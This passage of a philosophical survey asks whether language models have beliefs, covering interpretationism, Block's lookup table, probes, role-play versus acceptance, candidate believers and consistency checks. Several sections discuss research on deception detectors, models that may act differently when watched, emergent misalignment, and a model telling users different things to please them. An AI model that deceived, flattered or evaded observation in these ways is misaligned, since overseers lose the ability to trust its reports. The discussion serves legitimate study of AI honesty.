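- One is 80 percent confident that 350°F is right and 20 percent confident in 450°F. It gives correct advice a value of 1 either way. Recommending 350°F is worth 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, and recommending 450°F is worth 0.2 × 1 = 0.2.
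- The other thinks the two temperatures equally likely, but gives correct advice a value of 1.6 if 350°F is right and only 0.4 if 450°F is. Its totals are 0.5 × 1.6 = 0.8 and 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2.

If the second model's values differ from the first's by these same factors for every action, the two will make the same choice every time. New evidence won't make their choices differ, because Bayes's theorem multiplies the products of probability and value for each state by the same likelihoods in both models. Asking the models how confident they are might distinguish them, but only if we assume that both models' values favor reporting their confidence honestly.

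A charitable interpreter would choose the first description, because it would be odd for a model to care four times as much about good advice in a world where cakes bake at 350°F. But this is a judgment about what is reasonable to want, and nothing in the model's choices supports it. Where charity doesn't favor one interpretation over another, Dennett accepts that there may be no deeper fact that settles the matter. If there isn't, the question of which interpretation describes the model's real beliefs has no answer, much as Quine thought there was no single correct translation of "gavagai".

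### Block's lookup table

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block argued against defining conversational intelligence as the disposition to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks, because he thought having the right dispositions was not enough. He granted that a familiar objection to behaviorism doesn't work against this definition. A good enough actor could pretend to be in pain without being in pain, but it is hard to see how anything unintelligent could pretend perfectly to be intelligent.

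Block described a machine that responds sensibly to everything a person types just by searching a list. Programmers write down every sensible conversation up to a certain length. When a person types a remark, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. When the person replies, it looks for conversations that begin with all three lines, and so on. Block concluded that the machine isn't intelligent, and that intelligence therefore depends partly on how a system produces its behavior. He thought Martians with psychological mechanisms very different from ours could still be intelligent, as long as the mechanisms were of a suitable kind.

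The example also applies to belief. If the programmers all thought that cakes bake at 350°F, the machine would answer questions about it as they would, however the questions were worded, and would answer follow-ups as they would too. A purely behavioral theory seems to imply that the machine shares their belief.

Nobody could build the machine. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of strings 100 tokens long, perhaps 75 words, is

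50,000¹⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁴⁷⁰

The observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Most of the strings are gibberish, but even if only ten tokens made sense at each position, there would still be 10¹⁰⁰ strings left.

Interpretationists can reply that Block's lookup-table machine is irrelevant to real systems. A model with a trillion weights of 16 bits each stores 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, which is too few to hold a separate answer for every conversation it could have, so it must produce most of its answers by some more general method. This is a good reason to think that a language model isn't entirely a lookup table. But it could still use a small table for a particular subject, and a table with one row is enough to complete "bake at" with "350°F". The reply also doesn't save the interpretationist definition of belief, because Block's machine is conceivable and a definition of belief should be correct for conceivable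 cases as well as real ones.

*Behaviorism and psychologism* gives another reply. It accepts that the machine lacks intelligence but argues that the machine's linguistic behavior shows this, regardless of its inner process. For example, a list of conversations written years ago couldn't be used to find out whether the oven is on now. This reply works against the machine as described, but Block could add thermometer readings to the list of inputs. His objection would still apply to the larger table.

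An interpretationist can also accept that the machine believes things. Schwitzgebel acknowledges that behaviorism and interpretationism similarly imply that a block of balsa wood that somehow acted and reacted exactly like a believer would be a believer. His own theory avoids the full conclusion, because a table with no conscious experience would be only an in-between case. Lewis can avoid it too, because the physical facts he considers include how the machine works. Both of them count something besides behavior, whereas a purely behavioral theory does not. Such a theory can consistently accept the machine's beliefs, but doing so is a serious drawback if the theory was meant to capture what people ordinarily mean by "belief."

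### Whether to use the word

Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, recommends caution with the words "knows", "believes" and "thinks", because the better models get at mimicking human language, the easier it is to see them as more human than they are. His case is strongest for a bare model, which only predicts the next token. Asking it who first walked on the Moon amounts to asking which words are likely to come next, given its training text. Shanahan argues that belief ordinarily applies to agents that interact with the world and can check their beliefs against it. The word becomes more appropriate as developers build models into larger systems with tools, cameras or robot bodies.

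In Schwitzgebel's example, someone moves a patient's pills while a nursing robot is away. At pill time the robot goes to the old drawer, finds nothing, asks whether anybody has moved the pills and starts to search. The belief that the pills were in the drawer explains all of this behavior, including the robot's surprise. A bare language model can output the sentence "The pills are in the drawer", but it has no body with which to go and check. Text-only models can still get some evidence from a user's corrections, so the difference may be one of degree.

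In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) reply to two kinds of argument against attributing minds to models. One kind, which includes Shanahan's, appeals to where a model's behavior comes from, and the other appeals to the model's failures. They find neither decisive, partly because both tend to assume their conclusion. They argue that if a pen-pal seems coherent and motivated over a long correspondence, it is reasonable to assume the pen-pal has a mind until something counts against it, and that the same should apply to a machine. They limit this claim to states like belief and desire, which on many accounts require little of a system, and advise more caution about conscious experience.

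Their example of a failure is a model that miscounts the r's in "strawberry". The model may receive the word as the three tokens "str", "aw" and "berry", so the error is more like poor eyesight than poor reasoning. People also make systematic errors. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many answer two, although they know that it was Noah's. Cappelen and Dever make a similar point about children, who give irrelevant answers and invent things, yet no one doubts that they have minds. But a tester who excuses enough wrong answers can defend any attribution of belief, so each excuse needs its own evidence, such as the way "strawberry" is split into tokens.

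The pen-pal argument is weaker for language models than for people or animals. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) points out that nobody supposes an animal in apparent pain learned to act that way by imitating creatures in pain, whereas developers train language models to reproduce human conversation. Imitation is therefore a serious rival explanation for anything a model says that sounds like belief. But Schwitzgebel holds that a believer's causal history doesn't matter in itself. If a model that learned by imitating bakers would act as a believer does even in situations no baker ever wrote about, how it came to act that way makes no difference, at least for belief*.

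## Belief as an inner state with a particular role

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, probably a majority of contemporary philosophers of mind accept the core ideas of representationalism. On this view, a person who believes something has an inner representation of it that helps cause what they say and do. In the encyclopedia's example, Kai reads that garden snails are hermaphrodites, then thinks about other things for several days. Kai later remembers the fact while watching a video about molluscs and mentions it. Kai had the belief all along, because the representation was there to recall.

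Having a representation isn't enough, because people also represent things they doubt, hope for or merely imagine. It has to play the role of a belief. The encyclopedia lists four causal relations that philosophers have often seen as characteristic of this role. For a baker's belief that the oven is at 350°F, they are roughly these:

- Perception typically produces the belief. The baker looks at a working thermometer in good light and comes to believe what it shows.
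- Inference can produce it too. A baker who believes that the oven is at 350°F whenever its light goes off, and sees the light go off, will usually draw the conclusion.
- It combines with desires to produce intentions. If the baker wants a cake and thinks that putting the batter in now will produce one, they will usually decide to put it in.
- It leads to assertions. When conditions favor sincerity, the baker will tell people that the oven is at 350°F.

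Twenty answers about cakes bear directly only on assertion.

A state can also carry content without being a belief. Some marine bacteria contain tiny magnets that line up with the Earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere, the magnets guide the bacteria downward, away from oxygen-rich surface water that is toxic to them. The philosopher Fred Dretske held that the magnets represent the direction of safer water because indicating it is their function. But he didn't credit the bacteria with full beliefs, which he thought required a set of connected systems of this kind, shaped partly by learning.

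Representationalists disagree about the form the representations take. Jerry Fodor thought that people's representations are sentences in an innate language of thought, while others compare them to maps. Some language agents keep records in ordinary English and consult them when they plan, and *AI Wellbeing* argues that these agents have beliefs and desires in Fodor's sense. A model without such records that answers a question about cakes is a harder case, since any representation would have to be in its weights and activations.

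### Same outputs, different beliefs

Suppose two models give the same answers to every question about baking. One uses a state that represents the right temperature, and the other works out what a typical baker would say, which is always correct. A representationalist could hold that only the first model believes that cakes bake at 350°F, and that the second has, at most, beliefs about bakers. A purely behavioral theory would have to attribute the same beliefs to both.

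Representationalists think the inner difference matters because it explains behavior. *Against dispositionalism* (Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum 2017) uses an old card-sorting experiment to support this. People told to pick out the spades and clubs are faster and more accurate than people told to pick out the cards that are neither diamonds nor hearts, although the correct cards are the same. The paper's explanation is that the slower sorters represent the task with two negations and have to translate each card into those terms. A dispositionalist can reply that speed is also a disposition, so the two groups have slightly different dispositions, but this doesn't explain why they differ.

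Schwitzgebel has objected that representationalism requires definite answers to questions that may have none, such as whether someone who believes that there are eight planets also believes that there are fewer than 127. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum reply that the person may have stored the first claim but have to infer the second, which should usually take longer. This timing test doesn't carry over easily to language models, because a standard model does about the same amount of computation for every token. Researchers would have to look for the difference in the model's activations.

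The same two philosophers think that people store beliefs in separate fragments, which can contradict one another. David Lewis, for example, once believed that Nassau Street and a nearby railroad were roughly parallel, but his beliefs about their compass directions implied that they were roughly perpendicular. If models store beliefs this way, a model that gives different temperatures when a question is reworded may have two conflicting beliefs. Ren and colleagues, in their test for lying, instead counted inconsistent answers as showing that the model had no belief.

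### Four standards for a belief representation

With people, economists can make honesty pay. Someone states a probability x that a claim is true, and receives 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if it is true and 1 − x² dollars if it is false. If their real degree of belief is p, they expect to receive

p[1 − (1 − x)²] + (1 − p)[1 − x²]

The derivative of the expected payment with respect to x is 2(p − x), so the expected payment is highest when x = p. A baker who is 80 percent sure expects $0.84 for saying 0.8, but $0.80 for claiming to be certain.

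Herrmann and Levinstein (2025), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that a language model can't receive the money and may not care about it. They also thought that models' behavior was too limited to reveal stable beliefs, partly because models did no long-term planning. That reason has weakened now that coding agents plan and carry out long tasks. But researchers can still read and edit everything a model computes, which was their other reason for looking inside. One way to look inside is with a probe, a small classifier trained to read some property, such as the truth of a sentence, from a model's activations. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for the state that a probe finds, each of which can be met to a greater or lesser degree.

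Accuracy requires that, on questions where the model ought to have true beliefs, most of the sentences the state marks as true are true. This is required because true beliefs are supposed to help explain why models perform so well. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring only reasonable beliefs, as Lewis did, but thought reasonableness too hard to test. However, researchers can check accuracy only on settled facts, where many other properties coincide with truth. For example, a state that tracked whether a claim is both true and easy to verify online could get a perfect score without being a belief.

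Coherence requires the state's verdicts to fit together. A sentence and its paraphrase should get the same verdict, and degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability, such as P(not A) = 1 − P(A). Otherwise it would be hard to say what the model believed. If it were confident that seven is larger than two but doubted that two is smaller than or equal to seven, there would be no single view to attribute to it. However, a complete and consistent fiction is also coherent. Take a possible world w where cakes bake at 450°F, and a state that marks claims by whether they hold there:

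P(A) = 1 if A is true in w, and 0 otherwise

These numbers satisfy every law of probability. Twenty independent yes-or-no claims have 2²⁰, or about a million, coherent assignments of this kind, and only one of them is correct on all twenty claims.

Uniformity requires that one method of reading the state work across subjects. Researchers want this mostly so that they can check a method on cities and numbers, then use it to learn what a model believes about questions whose answers they don't know, such as how well a job candidate would perform. But a state that records what the asker expects could be just as uniform, since people have expectations about every subject. A model could also track truth differently for each subject. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that such a model would have beliefs in some sense, but without a single representation of truth.

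Use requires the model to draw on the state, in a way appropriate to belief, when it produces its output. Without this standard, a state that matched the truth perfectly could count as a belief even if it had no effect on the output. Researchers can test for use by editing activations. If they switch the state from true to false and the model starts denying that Paris is in France, it was probably using the state. But many states that aren't beliefs also affect the output, such as one that marks a word as plural. It is also hard to say which effects are appropriate to belief, because an honest model and a deceptive one would both do better with true beliefs but would use them differently.

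A state could pass all four tests without being a belief about the subject of the question. If researchers test a model only on settled facts, with well-informed askers, a state that records what the asker expects would be accurate, coherent and uniform, and the model might well use it. Only a question from a mistaken asker would show that the state tracks expectations instead of facts. The choice of questions therefore matters as much when researchers test inner states as when they test answers.

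### Representing the world without clearly having beliefs

Goldstein and Levinstein ask separately whether models represent the world and whether they have beliefs and desires, two questions that the four standards combine. They check models against five conditions from different philosophical theories and conclude that models represent the world. The conditions are that inner states carry information about the world, affect behavior, support recognizable reasoning, share the structure of what they represent, and come from a selection process.

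Their main example is Othello-GPT, which Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without any description of the board or the rules. Probes could nevertheless predict from its activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7 percent. This alone wouldn't show that the model represented the board, because the activations might record only the moves, and the probes might have learned to compute the board from them. So Li and colleagues edited the activations to encode a different board, and the model's predicted moves changed to match. The model also played equally well after an opening move that they had left out of its training.

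For structure, Goldstein and Levinstein cite an experiment with GPT-3, a text-only model. After seeing examples that matched names for reds with numerical color values, GPT-3 could match names for blues. For selection, they compare training to evolution because training keeps the weights that reduce errors. The evidence on structure may be weaker than it looks. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that models can have similar inner geometries without being sensitive to the same property of their inputs. Some evidence also suggests that Othello-GPT picks moves using thousands of narrow rules, and Goldstein and Levinstein acknowledge that this may make its behavior seem less psychological.

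Goldstein and Levinstein leave open whether language models have beliefs and desires, mainly because small changes in a prompt can change what a model does. If an inner representation doesn't guide behavior stably, it may not have the role of a belief. Coding agents are better candidates for having beliefs and desires, because they divide a task into steps, test their work and revise their plans. But users set the agents' goals, and in the cases they consider, each session starts with no memory of the last. Goldstein and Levinstein also suggest that a model may still have a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and say different things to different people to achieve it. Its beliefs would then be more stable than its answers, but its answers would be poor evidence of those beliefs.

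### The objection that behavior must come first

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, object to identifying a model's beliefs by listing the features of belief and finding an inner state that has them. They think this method is too fragile, partly because its results depend on which concepts researchers look for. In Othello-GPT, probes for "black" and "white" squares gave very different results from probes for "mine" and "yours". Similarly, a probe meant to detect truth might instead detect what experts widely believe.

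Friedman and Duede mainly worry that too many states fit the list. For example, a model might treat a claim as settled for the task at hand without believing it, and that state could also influence its output, appear across subjects and be fairly coherent. To distinguish it from belief, researchers would have to vary the evidence and the practical stakes and see what the model did. Friedman and Duede therefore want to begin with behavior, observed under different system prompts, requests, tools and conversation histories. They recommend severe tests, which a hypothesis would almost certainly fail if it were false. The cake paraphrases aren't severe, because a model that merely deferred to the asker would usually pass them too. A question from an asker who expected the wrong answer would be a more severe test.

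One comparison comes from neuroscience. Weakly electric fish find objects in the dark by sensing distortions in their own electric fields. Biologists first studied this sense by applying signals to the whole fish. After watching the fish hunt, they realized that prey produce much narrower signals. When they applied narrow signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

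A representationalist can accept all of this and add that the biologists found a mechanism inside the fish. They used the fish's behavior to work out where to look and what the mechanism was for. Researchers may likewise need varied behavior as evidence of the role a model's inner state plays, but that doesn't make belief a pattern in behavior. The use standard already requires a connection between the state and what the model does.

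Evidence from inside a model might also reveal what behavioral tests miss. In the vault example from Christiano and colleagues, developers may have no question that distinguishes the honest reporter from the human simulator. Friedman and Duede note that a model may behave differently when it detects that someone is observing it. They agree that inner methods are worth pursuing and deny only that these should be the largest part of the work. Their criticism of probes trained on fixed lists of sentences is convincing, but it does not refute representationalism as an account of belief.

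### An alien with a different architecture

In Schwitzgebel's *Two-Layer Metaphysics* (2024), an alien called Rudolfo arrives from Alpha Centauri, learns English and becomes a tax attorney. He eats oak trees whole and naps at the bottom of lakes, but he is otherwise easy to understand. He files his clients' taxes by April 15, gets anxious when a return might be late, and concludes that someone who filed on April 1 was on time. Schwitzgebel stipulates that Rudolfo has the conscious experiences one would expect, but that nobody knows how he works inside.

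Rudolfo spends every spring reminding clients that taxes are due on April 15. If representationalists say that we can know he believes this without scanning him, Schwitzgebel answers that their requirement about inner states is empty, because having the right dispositions turns out to be enough. If they say that we need the scan, then we don't yet know whether Rudolfo believes it, which is hard to accept.

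The second answer is a problem mainly for versions of the view that specify the architecture in detail. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum hold that the laws of cognitive science determine what counts as believing. One of their examples is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when they get evidence against something they believe. In a 1959 experiment, people did a boring task and then got either $1 or $20 to tell others it was fun. Those who got $1 later rated the task as more enjoyable, apparently because $1 was too little to justify the lie. If every believer had to follow laws like this one, Rudolfo might have no beliefs simply because contradictions didn't bother him. *AI Wellbeing* notes that someone with this kind of theory may also deny that language agents have beliefs, because their internal workings differ so much from people's. Such a theory seems too narrow to define belief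 for every possible creature.

A more general representationalism requires only some state with the right content and role, whatever its material or format. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about hard drives, which can use magnetic tape or lasers as long as they do the same job for the computer. Rudolfo almost certainly has such a state, because something in him has to preserve the date from when he learns it to when he files, and make it available when he plans, worries and talks to clients. His behavior is very good evidence of this even without a scan, but the requirement isn't empty. If a scan found only an enormous lookup table, these representationalists would have to conclude that he had never had the belief about the date, and Schwitzgebel wouldn't.

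Except in such cases, Schwitzgebel thinks the two views are compatible. Dispositions make it true that someone believes something, and representations may be how a particular species comes to have those dispositions. Rudolfo is an easy case because in the story he has all the dispositions of a believer, whereas testers have seen only a sample of any language model's dispositions. The fact that a model isn't built like a brain is no reason to deny that it has beliefs. But until testers know much more about its dispositions, it is worth checking whether the inner state that produces an answer of 350°F represents something about cakes or something about the person asking.

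## Belief, acceptance and role-play, and who holds the belief

Suppose a defense lawyer tells a jury that her client was at home on the night of a robbery. She may believe it, or she may only have accepted it for the trial, treating it as settled when she plans her questions and closing speech, whatever she privately thinks. An actor playing a lawyer could say the same sentence without believing or accepting it.

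In *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context*, Bratman (1992) argued that people act on what they accept as well as on what they believe. Practical pressures can make it reasonable to accept a claim in one context and not in another, even when the evidence is the same. The lawyer who builds her case on the alibi may not rely on it when deciding whether to trust the client with her belongings. People can also believe a claim without accepting it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Bratman's example of someone who believes that a ladder is stable but won't treat the matter as settled until they have checked, because so much depends on it. Bratman also distinguished acceptance from pretence. Unlike the actor, the lawyer risks her client's freedom by relying on the alibi.

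A language model could output "450°F" for several reasons. It might believe the figure, if training like that of Slocum and colleagues had worked as intended. It might accept the figure because a user asked it to plan a bakery's schedule on that assumption, and it would then work out every baking time from it. Or it might be playing a fictional cook who burns everything.

### Tests that work better on people

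With people, three changes usually help to tell these attitudes apart.

- **Change the stakes.** Offer the lawyer a bet, with her own savings, on where her client was. If she only accepted the alibi for the trial, she may refuse odds that a believer would take. The test needs some care, since even someone who believes that a ladder is stable may check it before a long climb.
- **Change the evidence.** Show her a video of the client outside the bank. If she believed the alibi, she will probably stop believing it. If she had only accepted it, she may drop it because it will no longer persuade the jury. The actor will carry on with the script.
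- **End the fiction.** After the curtain falls, the actor stops claiming that anyone was at home. A believer would say the same thing at dinner. The lawyer may also drop the claim once the trial is over, so this test is better at detecting belief than at distinguishing acceptance from pretence.

A language model normally receives all three changes as text, and it may take any description of a situation as an instruction to play along. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, by three researchers at Google DeepMind, gives examples of this problem for each test.

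One high-stakes example comes from an early version of a dataset in which a user asks a multiple-choice question about viruses. The user adds that a correct answer will help them make a bioweapon, that a wrong one will do no harm, and that the reply must be a single letter. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan, which would be an odd thing for a liar to admit. So although the wrong letter looks like a lie caused by the high stakes, the model may have taken the prompt as an instruction to answer wrongly instead of refusing.

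The model may also not believe the stakes are real. When researchers asked several Google models about the scenarios in Ren and colleagues' test for lying, the larger, newer models found most of the scenarios much less plausible than system prompts from real applications. Gemini 2.5 Pro often guessed that an AI safety researcher had written the scenarios. But the models might not have had these doubts if no one had asked.

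Changing the evidence is difficult because a statement in a prompt can be evidence, an instruction or both. The researchers told Gemini in its system prompt that it was Qwen, a different model. Telling it to stop roleplaying usually didn't work, and it called itself Gemini again only after extensive questioning and convincing evidence. But when the system prompt said "Pretend you are Qwen", telling it to stop was enough. The researchers concluded that the plain statement had changed what Gemini believed about itself. That is plausible, but a model that was only following instructions might behave the same way, because "pretend" implies that the pretence can end and "you are" does not.

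Asking the model to stop roleplaying seems easier. In Ren and colleagues' test scenarios, the researchers followed up with "You can stop roleplaying now. Can you tell me about yourself?" and Gemini almost always dropped its character. This is some evidence that it had been playing a part, though the researchers note that it doesn't settle what the model believed before they asked. By asking this way, they also told the model that it had been roleplaying, and a model that sincerely believed what it had been saying might take this as an instruction to start playing someone else.

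### The problem for deception detectors

A deception detector is a method for telling when an AI system is trying to mislead someone. To test one, researchers need examples they can confidently label honest or deceptive, and the right label depends on what the model believed at the time. Ren and colleagues inferred a model's belief from neutral questions and assumed that the model had the same belief under pressure.

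In one of their scenarios, the model is a secret service agent whom the President asks about a possible security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the President that the documents were safe and described its own rigid posture and steady voice, as a novelist might. Their test would count this reply as dishonest. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* questions that label, because an author who writes a lying character isn't trying to deceive the reader.

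Asking more questions in the same conversation may not help, because a model that is lying can keep lying. Researchers then have to infer its belief from its answers in other contexts, where it may believe something else. They would have the same problem if they ignored intent to deceive and looked for any statement the model believes to be false, because that also requires knowing what the model believes.

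The researchers think this is harder for models than for animals. Biologists can usually assume that an animal wants food, safety or a mate, and infer what it believes from what it does. It is much less clear what a model wants, if anything, and in an ordinary conversation all it does is make more statements. Coding agents may provide better evidence because their actions can contradict their statements.

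Evidence from inside a model might also help. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B to play 15 characters from the past, including Charles Darwin. They used a probe to score false claims that the character would have believed, such as that light travels through an invisible aether. On their scale, 0 is the average score of false statements and 1 is the average score of true ones. They also made the model assert each claim, told it that many experts disagreed, and recorded how often it stood by the claim.

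Fine-tuning on 300 answers in character made the performance convincing, but it raised the average score of these claims by only 0.05, and the model stood by them 14 percent of the time. More thorough character training raised the score by 0.12 and the rate to 62 percent. The comparison case was emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model broadly malicious. This raised the scores of falsehoods about historical atrocities by 0.28, and the model stood by 56 percent of a broader set of false claims.

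The fine-tuned model seems to be role-playing, since its answers changed a lot but its truth scores hardly moved. The thorough character training is harder to classify. It made the model about as stubborn as emergent misalignment did, but changed its truth scores less than half as much. Even ordinary role-play affected the probe somewhat, lowering its scores more for falsehoods the character would have rejected than for those the character would have believed. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may be tracking something merely related to belief, such as how likely a statement is to appear in text.

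Changing a model's role is another way to test whether training has taught it a belief or only a part to play. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) reports that when models were trained on immediate reactions that stem from a single belief, their choices on other tasks shifted toward that belief. In roles not used in training, the shift was 44 to 88 percent as large. If the models had only learned a part for particular roles, the shift should mostly have disappeared, so this is evidence that they learned something more general, though it still depended on the role.

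### Candidates for the believer

So far, "the model" has meant whatever holds the belief. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) compare several things the phrase could refer to.

In 2023 Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds proposed understanding what chatbots say as role-play. As Beckmann and Butlin describe this view, a model is a simulator that can produce a vast range of characters to suit the context, such as a physician or a Shakespearean villain. The simulator is not a mind, and the characters may be too numerous and short-lived to count as minds either, in which case nothing holds the beliefs the chatbot seems to express.

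Chalmers thinks we talk to something more stable, the thread, which is a series of instances that take over the same conversation from one another. According to Beckmann and Butlin, he rejects the weights because they are an abstract function, don't change during a conversation and produce very different behavior in different contexts. He rejects the hardware because successive messages may go to servers in New York, Texas and California, and each server may be handling many other conversations. A single instance avoids these problems, but some services switch models partway through a conversation, so one conversation can involve several instances.

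Beckmann and Butlin think that a switch of models replaces one mind with another. As a model processes each token, it stores vectors that it consults when it processes later ones. In Llama 3 70B, predicting the next word at the 101st token draws on

8 heads × 80 layers × 100 earlier tokens = 64,000

separate streams of information. These can include plans. When researchers asked Claude for a line to rhyme with "grab it", a feature for "rabbit" became active before it had started the line. A different model taking over halfway through would get the words so far but not the stored vectors, and might end the line with "habit" instead. This is a good argument about plans. It is weaker for a belief about baking temperatures, because the new model probably has much the same information in its own weights.

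The last candidate is the persona, which Beckmann and Butlin define as a stable, recurring character with broadly coherent beliefs, values and traits. They cite a study in which Lu and colleagues had three models play 275 roles and compared the activations. In Gemma 2 27B, four dimensions accounted for 70 percent of the variation between roles. The most important dimension ran from the usual helpful assistant to characters such as ghosts and demons.

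Beckmann and Butlin also ran a small experiment on Qwen 3 32B, using a conversation that had led it to adopt a persona that claims to be conscious. They edited the vectors the model had stored while producing its earlier words, moving them toward the assistant persona, and left the text unchanged. They asked it ten times who it was. It called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time without the edit and a language model every time with it.

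If personas are the believers, one view is that each believer lasts only as long as a persona stays active in one conversation. Another is that a single believer exists wherever the same model adopts the same persona. The second view requires personas to have clear boundaries, and evidence that they do is still limited. Not every role would count as a persona. Beckmann and Butlin deny that there is a Darwin persona, partly because Sturgeon and colleagues found that historical roles were shallow.

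### How the choice changes the verdict

Suppose a model sincerely answers 350°F in one conversation and 450°F in a later one. Whether this is incoherence, disagreement or a change of mind depends on what the believer is. In the first column of the table below, both conversations use the same model and persona.

| Believer | Two separate conversations | One conversation, after a switch of models | One conversation, after a change of persona |
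|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | One believer contradicts itself | Two believers disagree | One believer contradicts itself |
| Instance | Two believers disagree | Two believers disagree | One believer changes its mind |
| Thread | Two believers disagree | One believer changes its mind | One believer changes its mind |
| Persona in one conversation | Two believers disagree | Two believers disagree | Two believers disagree |
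| Persona across conversations | One believer contradicts itself | Two believers disagree | Two believers disagree |

The choice of who holds the belief also affects Ren and colleagues' test for lying. If each instance holds its own beliefs and the neutral questions go to a fresh instance, the test compares what one instance said with what another believes. That can show a lie only if the two instances share the belief. Whether they do is an empirical question, though they probably do for a common fact such as a baking temperature.

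Beckmann and Butlin consider the contradiction in the last row. Two users might give the same persona credible but incompatible accounts of a recent event, so that one believer accepts both. Beckmann and Butlin say this is no stranger than a person believing different things at different times, because different experiences explain the different beliefs. But a person can remember the earlier belief and correct it, while information from one conversation may never reach the other.

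### Fragmented belief

People can also have information that they can use in some situations but not in others. *Fragmentation and information access* (Elga and Rayo, 2019) gives the example of Jack, whose neighbor Beatrice Ogden lives in apartment 23-H. Jack can't remember who lives in 23-H when someone asks him, but if they ask how he knows Beatrice Ogden, he immediately replies that she's the person in 23-H. If he simply believed that she lives there, we would expect him to be able to answer both questions, and if he didn't, we would expect him to be able to answer neither.

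Elga and Rayo therefore describe a mind with an access table, which lists the information available to someone in each kind of situation. In a more general version, each situation c has its own set of probabilities, and a rational agent in that situation chooses the action a with the highest value of

Σ P_c(s) × U(a, s)

This is the earlier expected-value formula, except that the probabilities now depend on c. A model might give 350°F a probability of 0.9 when someone asks about cakes and only 0.5 when it is programming an oven. The model could then be one believer with patchy access to what it knows, so conflicting answers wouldn't necessarily mean there are two believers or no belief.

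An access table with a separate row for every prompt could accommodate any answers, but it would only list what the model does. Elga and Rayo therefore want the situations to be broad enough to give a reasonably systematic description. "When programming an oven" might be broad enough, while "when the question has a typo in its fourth word" probably isn't. The comparison with Jack is also limited because nobody doubts that both of his answers come from one person, whereas whether the answers in two conversations come from one believer is part of the dispute.

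### Fictionalism about chatbots

A sceptic could say that the chatbot has no beliefs and that treating it as a believer is only a useful fiction. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, argues that a chatbot's words are literally meaningless, but that users treat them as meaningful in a game of make-believe. This differs from role-play, in which the model plays a part, because on Mallory's account the user does the imagining and the chatbot is a prop.

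People can learn real facts from such games. Someone told that the town of Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot can learn where it is by imagining Italy as a boot. Likewise, a user could imagine that a chatbot is telling them how to bake a cake, and end up with a good cake. Mallory thinks make-believe also explains why Joseph Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk alone with ELIZA, the program he had created. She may have been imagining a conversation without believing that the program understood her. Weizenbaum was startled by her request and worried that programs like ELIZA could produce delusions in normal people.

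On this view, a chatbot that says 350°F and then 450°F has neither contradicted itself nor changed its mind, because it never asserted anything. Mallory calls the words meaningless partly because chatbots lack communicative intentions and can't choose to follow a convention. He limited the argument to the chatbots of the time. The rabbit example somewhat weakens the point about intentions, since Beckmann and Butlin think the feature does much of what an intention does. But planning a rhyme is still far from intending to tell someone something.

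Mallory also separates whether a chatbot's words mean anything from whether its network represents anything. Similarly, a parrot's brain can represent the world even if its speech is meaningless. A fictionalist about chatbots can therefore accept that a model has an inner state that represents the right temperature for baking a cake, while denying that the model is telling anyone what that temperature is.

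## What consistency checks show

A chatbot that answers the same question with 350°F in one conversation and 450°F in the next has failed one of the simplest consistency checks. Researchers can count such failures without knowing the right temperature or settling who or what the believer would be. How much they learn about belief depends on which answers they compare.

### Kinds of check

Most checks are variations on five:

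- Paraphrase checks put one question in several wordings. If the answer changes with the wording, it depends partly on particular phrases and not only on what the question is about.
- Negation checks ask whether cakes bake at 350°F and, separately, whether it is false that they do. A model that answers yes to both may just have a habit of agreeing.
- Entailment checks ask about something that follows from the claim, such as whether a cake left at 450°F for the usual time will burn. Passing suggests that the claim connects to other things the model treats as true. *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) uses a similar idea, testing neighboring facts along with the target fact to tell a structured belief from an unstructured one.
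- Reversal checks ask about a relation from the other end. A model that can name the club where Oasis played their first gig should also be able to name the band that played its first gig there. If it can't, it may have learned an association that runs only one way.
- Probability checks ask for degrees of confidence and test whether they obey the laws of probability. They come closest to testing whether a single set of degrees of belief lies behind the answers.

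Older models often failed paraphrase and reversal checks. In 2021, Yanai Elazar and colleagues released ParaRel, a set of reworded fill-in-the-blank sentences, and found that models often completed the same fact differently when the wording changed. Lukas Berglund and colleagues later described the reversal curse, in which a model trained on "A is B" can fail to produce A when given B.

Reversal is still hard for later models. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026), the source of the Oasis example, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, with two wordings in each direction. A model counted as knowing a fact only if it usually got all four questions right. The best models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, could supply 95 to 98 percent of the facts when given the passage that led up to them, but failed to recall 25 to 33 percent when they had to answer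 without reasoning first. Reverse questions were harder than direct ones, except when the models could pick from a list of answers. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models had stored these facts but sometimes couldn't retrieve them, much like Jack, who remembered apartment 23-H only when someone asked about Beatrice Ogden by name. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) likewise attributes the problem to the order of words in training, not to a failure to understand inverse relations.

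### Turning a gap into a score

Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.60 to rain tomorrow and, when asked separately, 0.55 to no rain. If it treats these as fair prices for bets that each pay $1 if they win, it will pay $1.15 for both. Exactly one bet will win, so it gets back $1 and loses $0.15 whatever the weather. Philosophers call a set of bets like this a Dutch book.

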